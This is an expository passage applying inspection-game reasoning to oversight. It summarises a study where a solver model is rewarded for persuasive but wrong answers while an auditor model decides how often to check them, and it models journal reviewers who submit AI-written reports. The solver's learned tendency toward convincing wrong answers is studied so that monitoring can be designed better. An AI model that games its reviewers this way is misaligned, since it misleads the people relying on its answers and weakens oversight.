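An AI system can adjust to reviewers' checks if its developer trains it on their verdicts. Training makes rewarded outputs more likely and penalized outputs less likely. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, use "incentivized" only in this sense, without assuming that the system thinks about rewards. A public promise to check therefore doesn't change the system by itself. The checks have to take place and feed into training, so further checks have no effect on the system once training stops. During training, a reviewer who rejects a wrong answer also makes similar answers slightly less likely, while one who approves it unread makes them slightly more likely.

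Agarwal and colleagues model two AI systems in training. A solver answers questions, and an auditor decides whether to send each answer for closer examination. The solver gets some extra reward, Ω, for a persuasive but wrong answer. An audited wrong answer earns it *r*_M instead of the *r*_A it would otherwise receive. In the mixed equilibrium, the auditor examines a share of answers equal to

Ω/(*r*_A − *r*_M)

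which has the same form as *g*/(*g* + *f*). If Ω is 1 and the difference between the other two rewards is 5, the auditor examines 20% of answers. Doubling the difference halves this to 10% and leaves the share of wrong answers unchanged.

The share of wrong answers depends on the auditor's rewards. If the auditor gains 50 for catching a wrong answer and loses 1 for each audit, 2% of answers are wrong, as in the researcher's case. If the auditor also loses 1 for each false alarm, the share rises to 3.9%, because the penalty discourages auditing and the solver responds by giving more wrong answers.

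The principal, the person or organisation overseeing the training, wants correct answers and few unnecessary audits. Agarwal and colleagues argue that fixed rewards can't keep the solver and auditor in that state, because the auditor's incentive to check disappears as the solver improves. They propose a controller that keeps changing both systems' rewards as the systems adapt, instead of a commitment to a checking rate.

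They tried this with language models of about seven billion parameters. The solver wrote a program or declined, and the auditor could write a test meant to make the program fail. With the controller, wrong programs fell from 62% to 29% of all responses. With fixed rewards, or with the solver trained alone, the figure stayed at about 60%. On 400 problems from another collection, wrong programs made up 57% of responses with the controller and 84% with one of the fixed reward schemes. But on these problems the solver trained with the controller declined more often and solved fewer overall than the one trained with fixed rewards.

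These results come from one training run per method, so chance may explain some of the gap. The researchers also knew from automated tests which programs were wrong. Most people who review AI outputs have no such tests, so the results may not carry over to a system trained on their verdicts.

### Reviewers who hand in AI-written reviews

Sometimes reviewers themselves need inspecting. *Buying the Right to Monitor* (Hakobyan, 2026) models academic journals, whose unpaid reviewers can now have an AI system write a plausible report on a paper they haven't read. In the model, each reviewer can decline the invitation, read the paper, or submit an AI-written report.

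The model predicts that reviewers' behavior will change abruptly as AI improves. Suppose accepting an invitation is 2 units of trouble for a reviewer, reading the paper is between 0 and 6 units, spread evenly across reviewers, and a convincing report earns 5 units of credit. While AI-written reports are unconvincing, people accept only if reading is less than 3 units of trouble, and everyone who accepts reads the paper. Once an AI-written report earns 40% of the credit of a real one, submitting one without reading the paper is no worse for a reviewer than declining, so those who used to decline now accept and do that. The number of willing reviewers doubles, but only half of them read the paper, and only a third do when AI-written reports earn 60% of the credit.

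In Hakobyan's model, a journal editor can respond by screening for AI-written reports and by changing the share of papers the journal accepts. Authors compete by polishing their papers, which helps them only with reviewers who read. When many reviewers stop reading, authors polish less and are better off, but the editor learns less about which papers are good. Screening makes the remaining reports more informative but also revives the competition in polishing. If the editor has to avoid making authors worse off, the best policy combines screening with a higher acceptance rate to compensate them.

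In the main analysis, reviewers decide what to do as if there were no screening, so screening removes AI-written reports after they arrive but doesn't deter anyone from submitting them. Hakobyan mentions that reviewers might anticipate the screening but sets that case aside. The inspection game suggests that anticipation matters a great deal. When AI-written reports earn 60% of the credit, an undetected shirker ends up 1 unit better off than if she had declined. If a detected shirker gets no credit and a penalty of 4, she ends up 6 units worse off than if she had declined. An announced detection rate above 1/(1 + 6), or about 14%, would then make every shirker prefer to decline, and everyone who still accepted would read the paper.

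This calculation assumes that the screening never accuses an honest reviewer. *Inspector Leadership* points out that both sides have an interest in avoiding false alarms. A reviewer who spends 2 units of effort reading a paper gains 1 from accepting the invitation, but she would lose 9 if falsely accused, counting both the credit and the penalty. If more than one honest report in nine led to an accusation, she would do better to decline, and the journal would lose a reviewer who reads the papers.
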